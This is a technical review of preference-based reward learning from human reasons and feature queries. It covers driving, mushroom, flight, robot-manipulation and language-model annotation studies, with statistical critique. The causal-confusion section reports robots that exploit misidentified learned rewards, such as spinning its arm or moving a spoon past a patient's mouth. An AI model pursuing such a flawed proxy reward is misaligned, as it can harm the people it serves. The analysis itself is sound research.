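| is one I would like to ride in the car with | 14.41 | < .001 |
| is the right combination of safety and efficiency | 15.05 | < .001 |

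A preference of 74% is large enough to matter to a passenger, but it comes from only 10 people. The 95% confidence interval would be about 65% to 83% if the 100 choices were independent, but each participant's 10 choices all compare the same two learned reward functions. If one unusually good or bad reward function decided all 10 of a participant's choices, the study would contain only 10 independent observations, and the interval would be about 47% to 100%. The appropriate interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second.

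The participants liked the feature queries. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated them on average 5.8 for usefulness, 5.9 for making the car's workings more transparent and 6.3 for improving their own comparisons. They said they would answer such questions to help the car learn, even though it was extra work. They also described the robot that asked these questions as more intelligent, effective and trustworthy. The participants had used both methods and could tell which one asked for reasons, so their ratings may partly reflect how attentive the robot seemed.

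### Equal questions, unequal effort

Basu and colleagues' main claim is that the system learns a better reward from rich queries "given the same budget of queries", but each rich query asks for two answers. A participant who skipped nothing gave 40 answers in the rich condition and 20 in the other, so one would expect the system to learn something from the additional 20. To show that asking for reasons is more efficient, a study would have to compare 20 rich queries with 40 comparisons, or give both methods the same amount of time. The simulations ran each method for up to 40 questions, so their data would allow a comparison at equal numbers of answers, but Basu and colleagues don't report one.

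Counting answers may undervalue feature queries, because the passenger has to watch two simulated drives before a comparison but needs no more watching to name a feature afterwards. In the three-passenger example, the large pair yields 0.77 bits as a rich query, 40% more than the 0.55 bits it yields as a comparison. If further comparisons were as informative as that one, adding the feature query would be worthwhile only if it took less than 40% as long as a comparison. That seems achievable. Raghavan and colleagues' participants judged a word in about a fifth of the time they needed for a document, though judging a word is a different task from explaining one's own choice. Basu and colleagues don't report answer times for either kind of question, so this calculation isn't possible for their study.

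Answering questions takes mental effort as well as time. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* compared four ways of teaching a robot in a user study and found significant differences in mental load and usability. Evaluating was the most demanding, and showing and categorising were the least. A question about reasons may therefore not be as easy as a choice. Merker and colleagues found that people reported less workload in comparisons when the robot named the feature to attend to, although some felt constrained and wanted to balance the features themselves. But that cue narrows the task, while a feature query adds another one, so a feature query may not reduce workload in the same way.

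The driving study does not appear to have been independently replicated, and no later experiment appears to give comparisons and rich queries equal time. Basu's doctoral dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), covers the same experiments and then moves on to series of linked comparisons. Peng and colleagues come closest to an equal-time test, since they recorded time and frustration for 36 people, but they too gave every group the same number of questions.

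Later methods for choosing questions can take the effort into account. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based for example on the time the person needs to answer, and stop asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. *INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, lets the robot choose between kinds of interaction as it learns, and the designer can set a penalty for each kind. With measured answer times, a system could use the same calculation to decide after each comparison whether to ask for the reason or go on to the next pair.

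## Asking about every feature, and learning from what people leave out

When a passenger names distance as the decisive feature, the car's system learns little about how they feel about speed or lane position. To learn more from each pair of options, Peng and colleagues ask people which option they prefer on each feature and have them describe in their own words which features were important. They treat any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant.

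### One loss for two kinds of answer

Their main example is a forager who chooses between mushrooms. Each mushroom has a texture, colour, shape, height, heaviness and smell, and each feature has three possible values, such as stinky, neutral and pleasant for smell. One mushroom can't have "more colour" than another in the way that one car can have more speed. The system therefore learns a score for each value of a feature as well as a weight for the feature:

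R(A) = w₁r₁(A) + w₂r₂(A) + … + w_n r_n(A)

This is the weighted sum from the driving example, but it replaces the amount of feature j with r_j(A), the score of mushroom A's value on that feature.

The forager answers one comparison ("A or B?") and one feature comparison for each feature ("Whose colour do you prefer?"). The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each answer. For a feature comparison, it uses only the scores on that feature:

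P(A's value over B's on feature j) = exp(r_j(A)) / [exp(r_j(A)) + exp(r_j(B))]

Training adjusts the scores and weights to minimise a loss, which is a number that grows when the model gives low probabilities to the answers people actually gave. Each answer adds −ln(P), where P is the probability that the model gave to it. An answer with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22, and one with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61. Peng and colleagues calculate this separately for the two kinds of answer and combine the results:

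Loss = (1 − λ) × (loss on comparisons) + λ × (loss on feature comparisons)

The mixing parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the system learns from comparisons alone. At λ = 1 it ignores them and learns only from feature comparisons, so it can't learn the weights, because w_j doesn't appear in the formula for feature comparisons. Peng and colleagues tried a range of values and found that 0.5 consistently worked best.

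At λ = 0.5, minimising the loss is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities of all the answers. This treats the answers as independent, as Basu and colleagues did in the driving study, although Peng and colleagues keep only the best-fitting reward function instead of a belief over many. But the two kinds of answer don't have equal influence at this value. In their formula as written, each pair of mushrooms adds one comparison and six feature comparisons. An untrained model gives every answer a probability of 0.5, so six sevenths of the initial loss comes from the feature comparisons.

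A forager who doesn't care about smell has no good answer to "Whose smell do you prefer?" In the simulations, an answer counts as 1 if the person prefers A and as −1 otherwise, so this forager would appear to prefer B's smell every time. If the pairs come in random order, these answers favour no particular smell in the long run, but they could mislead the system over the first few pairs.

### Swapping the features that nobody mentioned

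Linguists call it pragmatic inference when a listener concludes more from a remark than its words state. If a forager explains a choice with "the colour and the shape", most listeners will assume that the smell didn't matter. Peng and colleagues use this assumption to create extra training data by swapping the values of an unmentioned feature between the two options and keeping the recorded choice.

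In their smallest example, each option has two features, the first of which might be the amount of poison. A person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says the first feature was the important one. The system swaps the second feature's values between the two options and adds the new pair to its data, with (0, 2) preferred to (10, 1).

The number of extra pairs grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose mushrooms A and B differ on all six features and the forager picks A for its colour and shape. The system can swap each of the other four features or leave it alone, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. One of these is the original pair, so a single answer produces 15 extra labelled pairs.

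Now suppose that smell also mattered and the forager forgot to mention it. Of the 15 extra pairs, 8 swap the smell and may carry a false label. Whether they do depends on how much smell contributed to A's lead over B, as these invented numbers show:

| Contribution of colour and shape | Contribution of smell | A's lead in the original pair | A's lead after swapping smell | Label "A is better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
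| +4 | −2 | +2 | +6 | True |
| +4 | +2 | +6 | +2 | True |
| +4 | +5 | +9 | −1 | False in all 8 pairs |

The label becomes false only if smell contributed more to A than colour and shape together. So a forager who names the most important features can forget one other feature without making any label false, but forgetting several is riskier. If smell contributed 3 and texture 2, swapping only one of them leaves A ahead, but swapping both puts B ahead by 1. That happens in 4 of the 15 extra pairs.

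Correct labels can mislead the system too. Across the original pair and its 15 variations, colour and shape favour A every time, while smell favours A in 8 pairs and B in the other 8. Whatever the weights on the other features, the loss on these 16 pairs is lowest when smell has a weight of zero. If smell contributes +2, as in the second row of the table, every label is true, but the system still learns that smell doesn't matter. It can correct this only if the forager mentions smell when explaining other choices or enough of the original comparisons depend on it.

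The swap therefore relies on a person's explanation much more heavily than the formula in the driving study does. Basu and colleagues' rationality coefficient for feature answers allows for mistaken reasons, whereas the swapped pairs enter the data as if the person had chosen between them. The swaps also give short explanations more influence. A forager who names one feature out of six adds 32 labelled pairs to the data, counting the original, and one who names five adds 2. Unless the engineer corrects for this, the first answer counts 16 times as much, even if the forager was just in a hurry. An obvious remedy would be to give the swapped pairs less weight in the loss, but Peng and colleagues don't report testing any remedy.

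As a precaution, the system does not vary the unmentioned features freely. With three values for each of four features, and both mushrooms varying independently, that would turn one answer into 6,561 pairs. It would also be valid only if those features were irrelevant in general. Suppose both mushrooms smell neutral, so the forager has no reason to mention smell. A system that varied smell freely would invent a pair in which A stinks and B smells pleasant, and record that the forager prefers A.

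The cautious variant, which Peng and colleagues use, swaps only the values that occur in the pair. If A and B both smell neutral, swapping their smells changes nothing, so it doesn't matter that the forager left smell out. The variant assumes only that the unmentioned features were irrelevant to this choice, given the values in the pair. It still goes wrong if A smells pleasant and B neutral, and the forager cares about the difference but doesn't think to mention it. Peng and colleagues leave a comparison of the two variants to future work.

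### Mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues compared four types of question on the mushroom task to find out which part of the method helps. The last column is the number of answers a person gives for each pair if they compare all six features, counting the description as one answer.

| Type of question | What the person provides for each pair | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison only | The preferred mushroom | 1 |
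| With feature comparisons | The preferred mushroom and the preferred value of each feature | 7 |
| With a description | The preferred mushroom and the features that matter | 2 |
| With both | All of these | 8 |

Peng and colleagues first simulated foragers who made no mistakes. Of the six true reward functions, two depended on one feature, two on three features, and two on all six. They measured accuracy as the probability that the learned model assigned to the truly best option, averaged over five training runs.

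The system needed the fewest pairs when it had both feature comparisons and descriptions. It did slightly worse when one of them was missing, and worst when both were missing and it had only overall comparisons. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. Peng and colleagues show these results as learning curves and don't state the size of the gains in the text.

The gain is larger with one relevant feature because of how the swaps work. A simulated forager names the features that matter in the true reward function, so a single answer shows that the other five have no weight, and the first pair can produce up to 31 extra pairs. When all six features matter, the forager names all six and there's nothing left to swap. Peng and colleagues credit both the feature comparisons and the descriptions with faster learning for all three kinds of reward function, but under their procedure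 the swaps can't explain a gain when all six features matter. They believe that people's real preferences usually depend on only a few features, and the practical value of the swaps depends on whether that's true.

These simulations are also the best case for the swaps, because an unmentioned feature always had a weight of exactly zero, so no swapped label could be wrong. As in the driving study, the methods got the same number of pairs but different numbers of answers. Ten pairs gave 10 answers with comparisons only and 80 with the full method.

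The flight task is a harder test because people wrote the descriptions. Each flight has eight features: its arrival time before a meeting, its price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop, and a yes-or-no feature for each of four airlines. Peng and colleagues took 20 randomly generated reward functions from an existing dataset, along with people's descriptions of them. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The language model GPT-4 converted each description into a list that marks every feature as relevant or irrelevant. The list omits the direction of the preference, even when the person states it, so the system has to learn the direction from the comparisons.

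The full method again learned an accurate reward from fewer pairs than comparisons alone. The descriptions were probably incomplete. Each of the eight weights was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so if all five values were equally common, six or seven features would matter in a typical reward function, but the person quoted above mentioned two. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method can tolerate some omissions. Some of the gain may come from the feature comparisons, which don't depend on the descriptions, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many features people left out or how accurately GPT-4 read the descriptions.

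Swapping can also produce options that couldn't exist. If A is an American Airlines flight, B is a Delta flight and the person mentions only American, the system swaps the Delta feature. Flight A then belongs to both airlines and flight B to neither. A model that adds up numbers can still process such flights, but they would be a problem for a system that has to show or generate them. Peng and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with text, where you can't simply swap the toxicity of two pieces of writing without changing anything else about them.

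### Thirty-six foragers

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and assigned 12 to each of three types of question: comparisons only, comparisons plus feature comparisons, and the full method. Everyone answered 30 questions, five for each of the six mushroom reward functions. The models that learned from answers to the full method were again the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

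Peng and colleagues taught participants to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from a reward function. Participants could consult the function while they answered, so they could look up which features affected the score. The study therefore tests how well people relay a preference they have in front of them. It doesn't show that they would know which features drove their own choices, or that they would mention all of them. The irrelevant features also had weights of exactly zero, so the assumption behind the swaps was correct whenever a participant copied the list properly. A real forager may care a little about smell but leave it out because colour matters more.

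Participants also rated the task on a scale from 1 to 7, and Peng and colleagues recorded how long it took. The table gives the p-values of one-tailed tests against the group that answered only comparisons.

| Compared with comparisons only | With feature comparisons | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| More frustrating | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Took longer | 0.03 | 0.41 |

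Neither group differed significantly from the comparison group in how accurately people felt they could communicate which mushroom was best. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them, and that the full method doesn't significantly increase effort.

With 12 people per group, the study can't establish that the effort was equal. If the full method really were more frustrating by half a standard deviation, a test of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. The reported t value for time corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.9. The full method could therefore take considerably longer than comparisons alone. (The tests are listed with 11 degrees of freedom, where two separate groups of 12 would give 22, but this barely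 changes the p-values.)

The pattern in the table is also odd. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the full method adds a written description to the feature comparisons, so it should take at least as much work as the comparisons alone. Perhaps people who had described what mattered found the comparisons easier afterwards, or compared only the features they had mentioned. The 12 people in that group may also have been quicker or more patient. A study in which each person tried all three types of question would better separate these explanations.

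### Scores with likes and dislikes

An earlier scheme also learns from what people leave out, but without comparisons. In *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (Gopalakrishnan and Soni, 2020), a person gives a single option a numerical score and names the features they liked and disliked. In the paper's example, someone scores an advertisement for a French restaurant and reports that they like French things but not advertisements about food. The person doesn't say how much each feature contributed to the score.

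The system starts with no features in its model and adds one only when the person names it. After each round of five options, it fits the weights to the scores with ridge regression, which finds the best-fitting weights while penalising large ones. As with the swaps, the system treats a feature the person hasn't named as irrelevant and gives it no weight, but here a single later mention is enough to bring the feature into the model, because the data contain no contrary pairs for it to outweigh. The system also tracks which features the person has seen and gives some priority to options with new ones, since people can't comment on a feature they haven't come across.

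Gopalakrishnan and Soni tested this on a simulated user who cared about roughly 10% of 200 features. An unpenalized regression would need at least 200 scores to determine 200 weights, but only about 20 once the user has named the relevant features. But finding those features takes time, because each option had only four features. About two thirds of randomly chosen options would contain nothing the user cared about, and their scores would be pure noise.

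Gopalakrishnan and Soni compared ways to choose the next option, and every version of the system received the named features, so the experiments don't measure how much those features helped. Their rule favours options that have uncertain scores and that the model predicts the user will like. It brought a modest gain in accuracy for strongly liked and disliked options. They added a lot of noise to the scores but none to the feature answers, so the simulated user never forgot a feature or named a wrong one. They suggest replacing the scores with comparisons or a few levels of preference, which would be easier for people to give.

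### Features that people choose themselves

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, criticise the mushroom method for relying on hand-designed features and for being tested only in simple settings where each choice stands alone. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep the feature comparisons but let people supply the features. An annotator watches two videos of a robot doing a task, types in a criterion such as "speed" or "carefulness", and says which video is better on it. Annotators can add as many criteria as they like.

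One reward model learns from all of these answers. It takes a video and the text of a criterion and returns a score for that criterion. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each feature comparison. Because the model builds on a pretrained model of images and language, it can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same feature. A criterion that the annotator doesn't mention adds nothing to the loss, so the model learns nothing from the omission.

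Annotators' behaviour in this study is a good reason for that restraint. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first judged whether each fold happened, and considered wrinkles and final alignment only once folding had become reliable. A system that generalised from the annotator's early silence about wrinkles would have concluded that they don't matter. The cautious swap would also have gone wrong if one early attempt was visibly less wrinkled than the other.

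Torne and colleagues also avoid combining the criteria into a weighted sum. They score every recorded attempt on each criterion and train the robot to reproduce the behaviour that goes with a given set of scores. An operator can then request high scores on all the criteria, or change the request without retraining. The system therefore never learns how much one criterion is worth relative to another, and someone has to choose the target scores.

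On four tasks with a real robot arm, using 20 attempts per method on each task, this approach beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. For the simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues also trained one rival system on overall preferences for the same number of pairs and another on the same number of individual comparisons, a check that the driving and mushroom studies lack. The table shows the results with their standard errors. Throughput measures how much of the task the robot completes in a given time.

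| Training data | Rearranging objects (success rate) | Placing a nut on a peg (throughput) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.08 |
| Overall preferences, same number of comparisons | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| Feature comparisons | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 1.19 ± 0.01 |

For rearranging objects, feature comparisons lose more than half of their advantage when the rival method gets as many comparisons, and the remaining gap is smaller than the standard errors. In the peg task, the advantage remains large. Torne and colleagues designed that task so that the robot had seen fast placements only on the left peg and slow ones on the right, and then had to be fast on the right. Separate scores for speed and location make it possible to request this combination, which a single overall score doesn't. Feature comparisons therefore seem to help most when the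 system has to recombine what it has learned, while much of their benefit in rearranging objects may come from having more answers.

In a task where the robot used a spatula to move toast onto a plate, people made 1,477 feature comparisons across 295 pairs of videos, or about five per pair, under 41 different labels. Torne and colleagues found that people gave each of these answers about 50% faster than an overall preference, since they watched each pair of videos only once. Five answers about one pair would take 2.5 times as long as a single overall preference if "50% faster" means half the time, or about 3.3 times as long if it means one and a half times the speed.

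## Using free-text reasons when no list of features exists

In the driving and mushroom studies, an engineer had named every feature and defined how to measure it. A reward network that learns from camera images has no such list. It converts each video into numbers, and nobody can say which of them represent speed or size. If a person explains, "I picked that one because it moved the larger cube", the system has no weight for size to raise.

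The choice itself may not show which feature matters either. Hwang and colleagues describe a robot arm learning to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training pair the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a network that ranks red boxes higher fits all the answers. It may then rank a small red box above a large blue one.

### Accurate on test pairs, wrong in use

Researchers call this failure causal confusion. The learned reward depends on something that accompanied the preferred behaviour but wasn't the reason for the preference. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied it in three simulated tasks where a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a patient or scratches an itch. They trained each reward network on 52,326 comparisons, with answers computed from a known true reward. They then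 trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success of the robot trained on the learned reward | Success of the robot trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast movement went with slightly higher reward. The robot could spin much faster than anything in those data, so even this weak correlation gave it a high score. Such behaviour scored higher under the learned rewards than the behaviour of the successful robots, so the fault lay in the rewards, not in how the robots learned to pursue them. Accuracy on new pairs didn't reveal the problem because those pairs contained the same coincidences as the training pairs.

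The robot did far better at reaching when Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and velocities, which play no part in the true reward. They suggest asking people which features are spurious, where possible, and removing those. But this again requires named features, and it wouldn't have fixed the feeding robot. Almost all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth, and the robot got credit for moving the spoon past the mouth to behind the patient's head. A person who said "the spoon was closer to the mouth" would have named the right feature without correcting this mistake.

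Choosing comparisons more carefully can help even when people give no reasons. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) simulated an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water calms whenever the agent stops, so in recordings that end at the goal, calm water predicts success, and a network may learn to reward stopping anywhere. Their method picks the recording whose rank would be most informative and uses comparisons to place it in an ordered list. In a version with lava along the way, the average return over five training runs was 17.65, against 8.70 with ordinary comparisons, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. The method also needs recordings in which the two explanations disagree, and there are none if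 the large box is red in every recording.

### Splitting the reward along the reason

Hwang and colleagues use the person's sentence in place of a feature's name. In their method, ReCouPLe, a pretrained language model converts the task description ("pick up the larger cube") into a list of numbers θ, and the reason ("the cube is larger") into another list ψ of the same length. A trainable network, the trajectory encoder, converts each trajectory A into a third list, φ(A). These lists are vectors, or arrows in a space with many dimensions. The reward is the dot product of the trajectory and the task:

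R(A) = φ(A) · θ

Training changes only the encoder. ReCouPLe projects φ(A) onto the reason, which gives the part of the arrow that lies along ψ:

φ∥(A) = [φ(A) · ψ / (ψ · ψ)] ψ

The remainder, φ⊥(A) = φ(A) − φ∥(A), is at right angles to the reason. The dot product of each part with θ splits the reward in two:

R(A) = R∥(A) + R⊥(A)

The table shows this with invented numbers in two dimensions, where ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). The example assumes that the encoder records size in its first number and colour in its second.

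| Cube that the robot picks up | φ | Reward along the reason | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: large red | (2, 1) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Training: small blue | (1, −1) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Test: large blue | (2, −1) | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Test: small red | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In training, the large cube leads by 2.0, of which 0.8 comes from its size and 1.2 from its colour. Swapping the colours makes the small cube red, and it wins by 0.4. If training could remove the effect of colour, the large cube would win by 0.8 in either colour.

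To achieve this, ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry formula to R∥ alone, so the encoder has to explain the choice by the part along the reason. It also restricts the remainder, in one of two ways:

- The equality variant adds the penalty [R⊥(A) − R⊥(B)]², which is 1.44 in the example. The penalty reaches zero only if the two trajectories are equally good apart from the stated reason.
- The inequality variant only encourages the reason to account for more of the preferred trajectory's lead than the remainder does. It also keeps the ordinary comparison loss on the total reward.

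Both variants include a term that limits the reason's share of the total reward, so the encoder can't put all of the reward into that part.

Hwang and colleagues recommend the equality variant when a few recurring reasons decide most choices and the trajectories differ little in other ways. The inequality variant suits data with many different reasons, where the trajectories also differ in other ways that matter. Like the swaps of Peng and colleagues, the equality variant uses what the person leaves out as evidence. If someone prefers one trajectory to another for its speed and smoothness but mentions only speed, the penalty pushes the encoder to represent the two trajectories as equally smooth.

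### Swapping the colours

To test the method, Hwang and colleagues simulated a robot arm that has to pick, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. In the test, they swapped the colours. The table gives the accuracy on new comparisons for picking, averaged over three training runs. In two experiments the network received the cubes' colour, size and position as numbers, and in two it received images.

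| Training method | Numbers, two tasks | Numbers, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, picking only | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Comparisons, all tasks | 0.600 | 0.707 | 0.167 | 0.533 |
| Reason as a separate score, without the split | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.960 |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.433 | 0.960 |

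Guessing would score 0.5, so the accuracy of 0.167 on images means the network followed the colour and favoured the small cube five times out of six. The method is meant for cases like images, where the network had no ready-made number for size, and the reasons helped most there.

The advantage was less consistent with numerical inputs. In the four-task experiment, the equality variant scored 0.860 on the pulling task, below both comparisons alone (0.907) and the method that used the reason without the split (0.913). Across all four tasks, it averaged 0.88, while comparisons alone averaged 0.86. Most of the confusion had already disappeared once the network had four tasks to learn from.

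Hwang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the restriction on the remainder, average accuracy on the two-task test fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the 0.71 achieved with comparisons alone. Giving the network the reason therefore helped little unless training also kept anything else from accounting for the choice.

Every pair came with the same reason, so the answer was completely predictable and carried no information by the measure used earlier. The reason still helped because it linked the two tasks. With comparisons alone, the network can learn to favour red when picking and blue when placing. ReCouPLe requires a single direction, "the cube is larger", to explain the choices in both tasks, and neither colour can do that. If picking were the only task, "red" would fit that direction as well as "large" does, because the encoder starts with no connection between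 the sentence and what happens in the trajectory. Hwang and colleagues don't report testing reasons with a single task, but by this argument we'd expect little benefit.

Accuracy on picking was still 0.783 when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, and 0.767 when half did. But the missing reasons would all have been identical to the ones the network had, so the test doesn't show how many reasons are enough when people give different ones. Varying the wording didn't reduce accuracy, which rose from 0.820 to 0.867 with 16 paraphrases, including "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked".

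Adding reasons made more difference than adding pairs. The equality variant scored 0.733 on picking with 200 pairs per task, while comparisons alone scored 0.693 with 2,000. If people could give accurate reasons at this rate, the benefit of writing a sentence would far outweigh the time it takes.

### Varied reasons and a new task

Hwang and colleagues used another simulator, Meta-World, to test whether reasons learned in some tasks help in a new task that has no comparisons of its own. They trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal. The new task was to lift the puck to the goal with no wall. The learned reward's accuracy on that task rose from 0.547 with comparisons alone to 0.663 with the equality variant and 0.627 with the inequality variant. That is a real gain over near-guessing, but a reward that ranks one pair in three wrongly is still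 poor. The test used 100 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. On pushing past the wall, one of the training tasks, accuracy fell from 0.893 to 0.843 with the equality variant.

In these tasks the reasons varied. The simulator's true reward is a weighted sum of components such as a firm grip or progress towards the goal. For each pair, a program drew one component at random, using a softmax over the components' contributions, much like Basu and colleagues' feature formula. It then supplied a prepared sentence for that component, such as "lifts puck cleanly". ReCouPLe needs no list of features, but the simulated person had one, with 15 sentences to go with it.

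Another test combined varied reasons with a misleading cue. In the pushing task, the floor was blue in all preferred trajectories and grey in the others, and in the task with the wall the colours were reversed. After Hwang and colleagues swapped the floors, comparisons alone scored 0.367 and 0.227 on the two tasks. The equality variant scored 0.713 and 0.760, and the inequality variant 0.793 and 0.900. This result is the best support for their advice to use the inequality variant when reasons vary.

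No person wrote these reasons. They were always correct in the cube tests and came from the true reward in Meta-World, so the tests didn't include misremembered choices or reasons that only sounded sensible. The results show what accurate reasons could contribute. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect, and suggest asking for them only where they should help most.

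### Reasons written by people

Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, collected free-text reasons but still used a list of features. Participants watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot moving between three people to reach a goal. After choosing a video from each pair, they could type why they preferred it. GPT-4 then matched the text to a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature the person mentioned, it also labelled whether they approved of the robot's behaviour and whether the value was high or low.

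The system uses the person's reason to find the relevant stretch of the chosen video. If someone liked the "slower pace", it finds where the robot was slowest, and training raises the reward there. If the person disliked something about the chosen video, training lowers the reward in the matching stretch. The reason therefore helps the network learn when the robot did well, which a choice between whole videos does not show.

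Holk and colleagues asked two groups of 20 people to make choices, with each person judging 20 pairs. One group could also give reasons. The robot trained with reasons reached a reward just above 0.8, while the one trained on choices alone reached about 0.6. Each group's answers were pooled to train its reward network, so there was only one set of answers per method, and an unusually careful group could have produced part of the difference. Both groups also judged the same number of pairs, although the group that could give reasons had more to do.

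Participants in the study left the box blank after 39% of their choices. Judged against a human reader's interpretations, GPT-4 was 86% accurate at identifying features, 77% at identifying approval, and 80% at identifying high or low values. In 11.5% of cases it reported a feature that the person hadn't mentioned. Holk and colleagues consider this more serious than missing a feature, because a missed feature only returns the system to an ordinary comparison, while an invented one can mislead it. GPT-4 made most of its mistakes about speed, perhaps because a faster robot reaches the goal sooner but makes the people around it feel less safe.

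Annotators for Torne and colleagues typed in their own open-ended criteria, but these were headings for further comparisons, not explanations of a choice. Torne and colleagues object that ReCouPLe first has to learn a space that connects language to trajectories, and then uses the language only to sharpen a single overall score. The pretrained model behind their own method might also help with the red cube, because it may connect the word "larger" with larger objects before training begins. However, none of their experimental questions concerns misleading cues.

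### Simulated descriptions

A reason explains one choice, but people can also make general remarks, such as "it's bad to be in this position and speed up". In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated such descriptive feedback without text. They grouped similar state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters and labelled each cluster with its average true reward. In ten simulated environments, they compared these descriptions with ratings, ordinary comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and comparisons between two clusters.

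Descriptions and cluster comparisons generally led to the best behaviour, with exceptions such as a swimming task in which demonstrations did better. Descriptions were also more robust when Metz and colleagues added noise to the feedback. But the number of labels is a poor measure of how much information each method received. A description gave the network a numerical reward for a single moment, while an ordinary comparison gave it one choice between two stretches of up to 50 steps and left it to work out which steps mattered.

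Cluster comparisons are closer to a fair test, since each is also just a choice. Their good results suggest that some of the benefit comes from asking about single moments instead of long stretches. Holk and colleagues also apply written reasons to single moments. People would find either kind of question hard to answer in this form, because the clusters are averages of sensor readings and motor commands. Metz and colleagues concede that such feedback would be hard to collect in practice, and point to earlier work that presents clusters of states to people as pictures.

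## Asking annotators of language-model answers what decided their choice

Developers of language models collect reasons on a larger scale than roboticists do. Their annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from thousands of these comparisons to score new answers. Like a network that learns from camera images, this reward model starts without a list of features. Annotators can easily name features such as accuracy or tone, and for many datasets they answer questions about a fixed list of features, which researchers in this field call dimensions, aspects or attributes.

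### What one record can teach

Suppose a user asks when a 90-minute film that starts at 7.45 will end. Answer A is just "9.15", which is correct. Answer B works through the sum in a friendly tone but gets 9.05. An annotator picks A and can give more information about this choice in four ways.

| Format | What the annotator might enter | What a reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on each feature | A: accuracy 5, clarity 3, tone 2. B: accuracy 1, clarity 4, tone 5 | How good each answer is on each feature |
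| Preference on each feature | Accuracy: A. Clarity: B. Tone: B | Which answer is better on each feature |
| Ticked reasons | Accuracy | Which feature decided the choice |
| Written justification | "B explains the steps but gets the time wrong" | What the mistake was, once a program has interpreted the text |

The first two formats can reveal what decided the choice only when the features conflict. Here they do, because B leads on clarity and tone but wasn't chosen, so accuracy must have outweighed both. How much a justification reveals depends on what the annotator bothers to write.

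### How the datasets ask

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) combined two of these formats. Annotators first rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer was better and by how much, with no option for a tie, and wrote a justification. Three to five people judged most pairs, and 7,118 pairs remained after filtering.

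The follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 pairs, again with three to five annotators each. More than 6,400 people took part, including software engineers for the programming questions. They justified each choice in one or two sentences, with 10 to 50 words in total.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes the MultiPref dataset, in which annotators state which of two answers is more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, as well as which they prefer overall. The dataset has 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers.

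PRISM comes closest to collecting a list of reasons. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), 1,500 people from 75 countries first described how they wanted a language model to behave, then wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) explains that participants then judged a set of attributes twice, once for their highest-rated answer alone ("performance attributes") and once for that answer relative to the others ("choice attributes"). PRISM therefore separates what people value in general, how good an answer is, and what sets it apart from the others. Only the choice attributes correspond to the driving study's question about the decisive feature.

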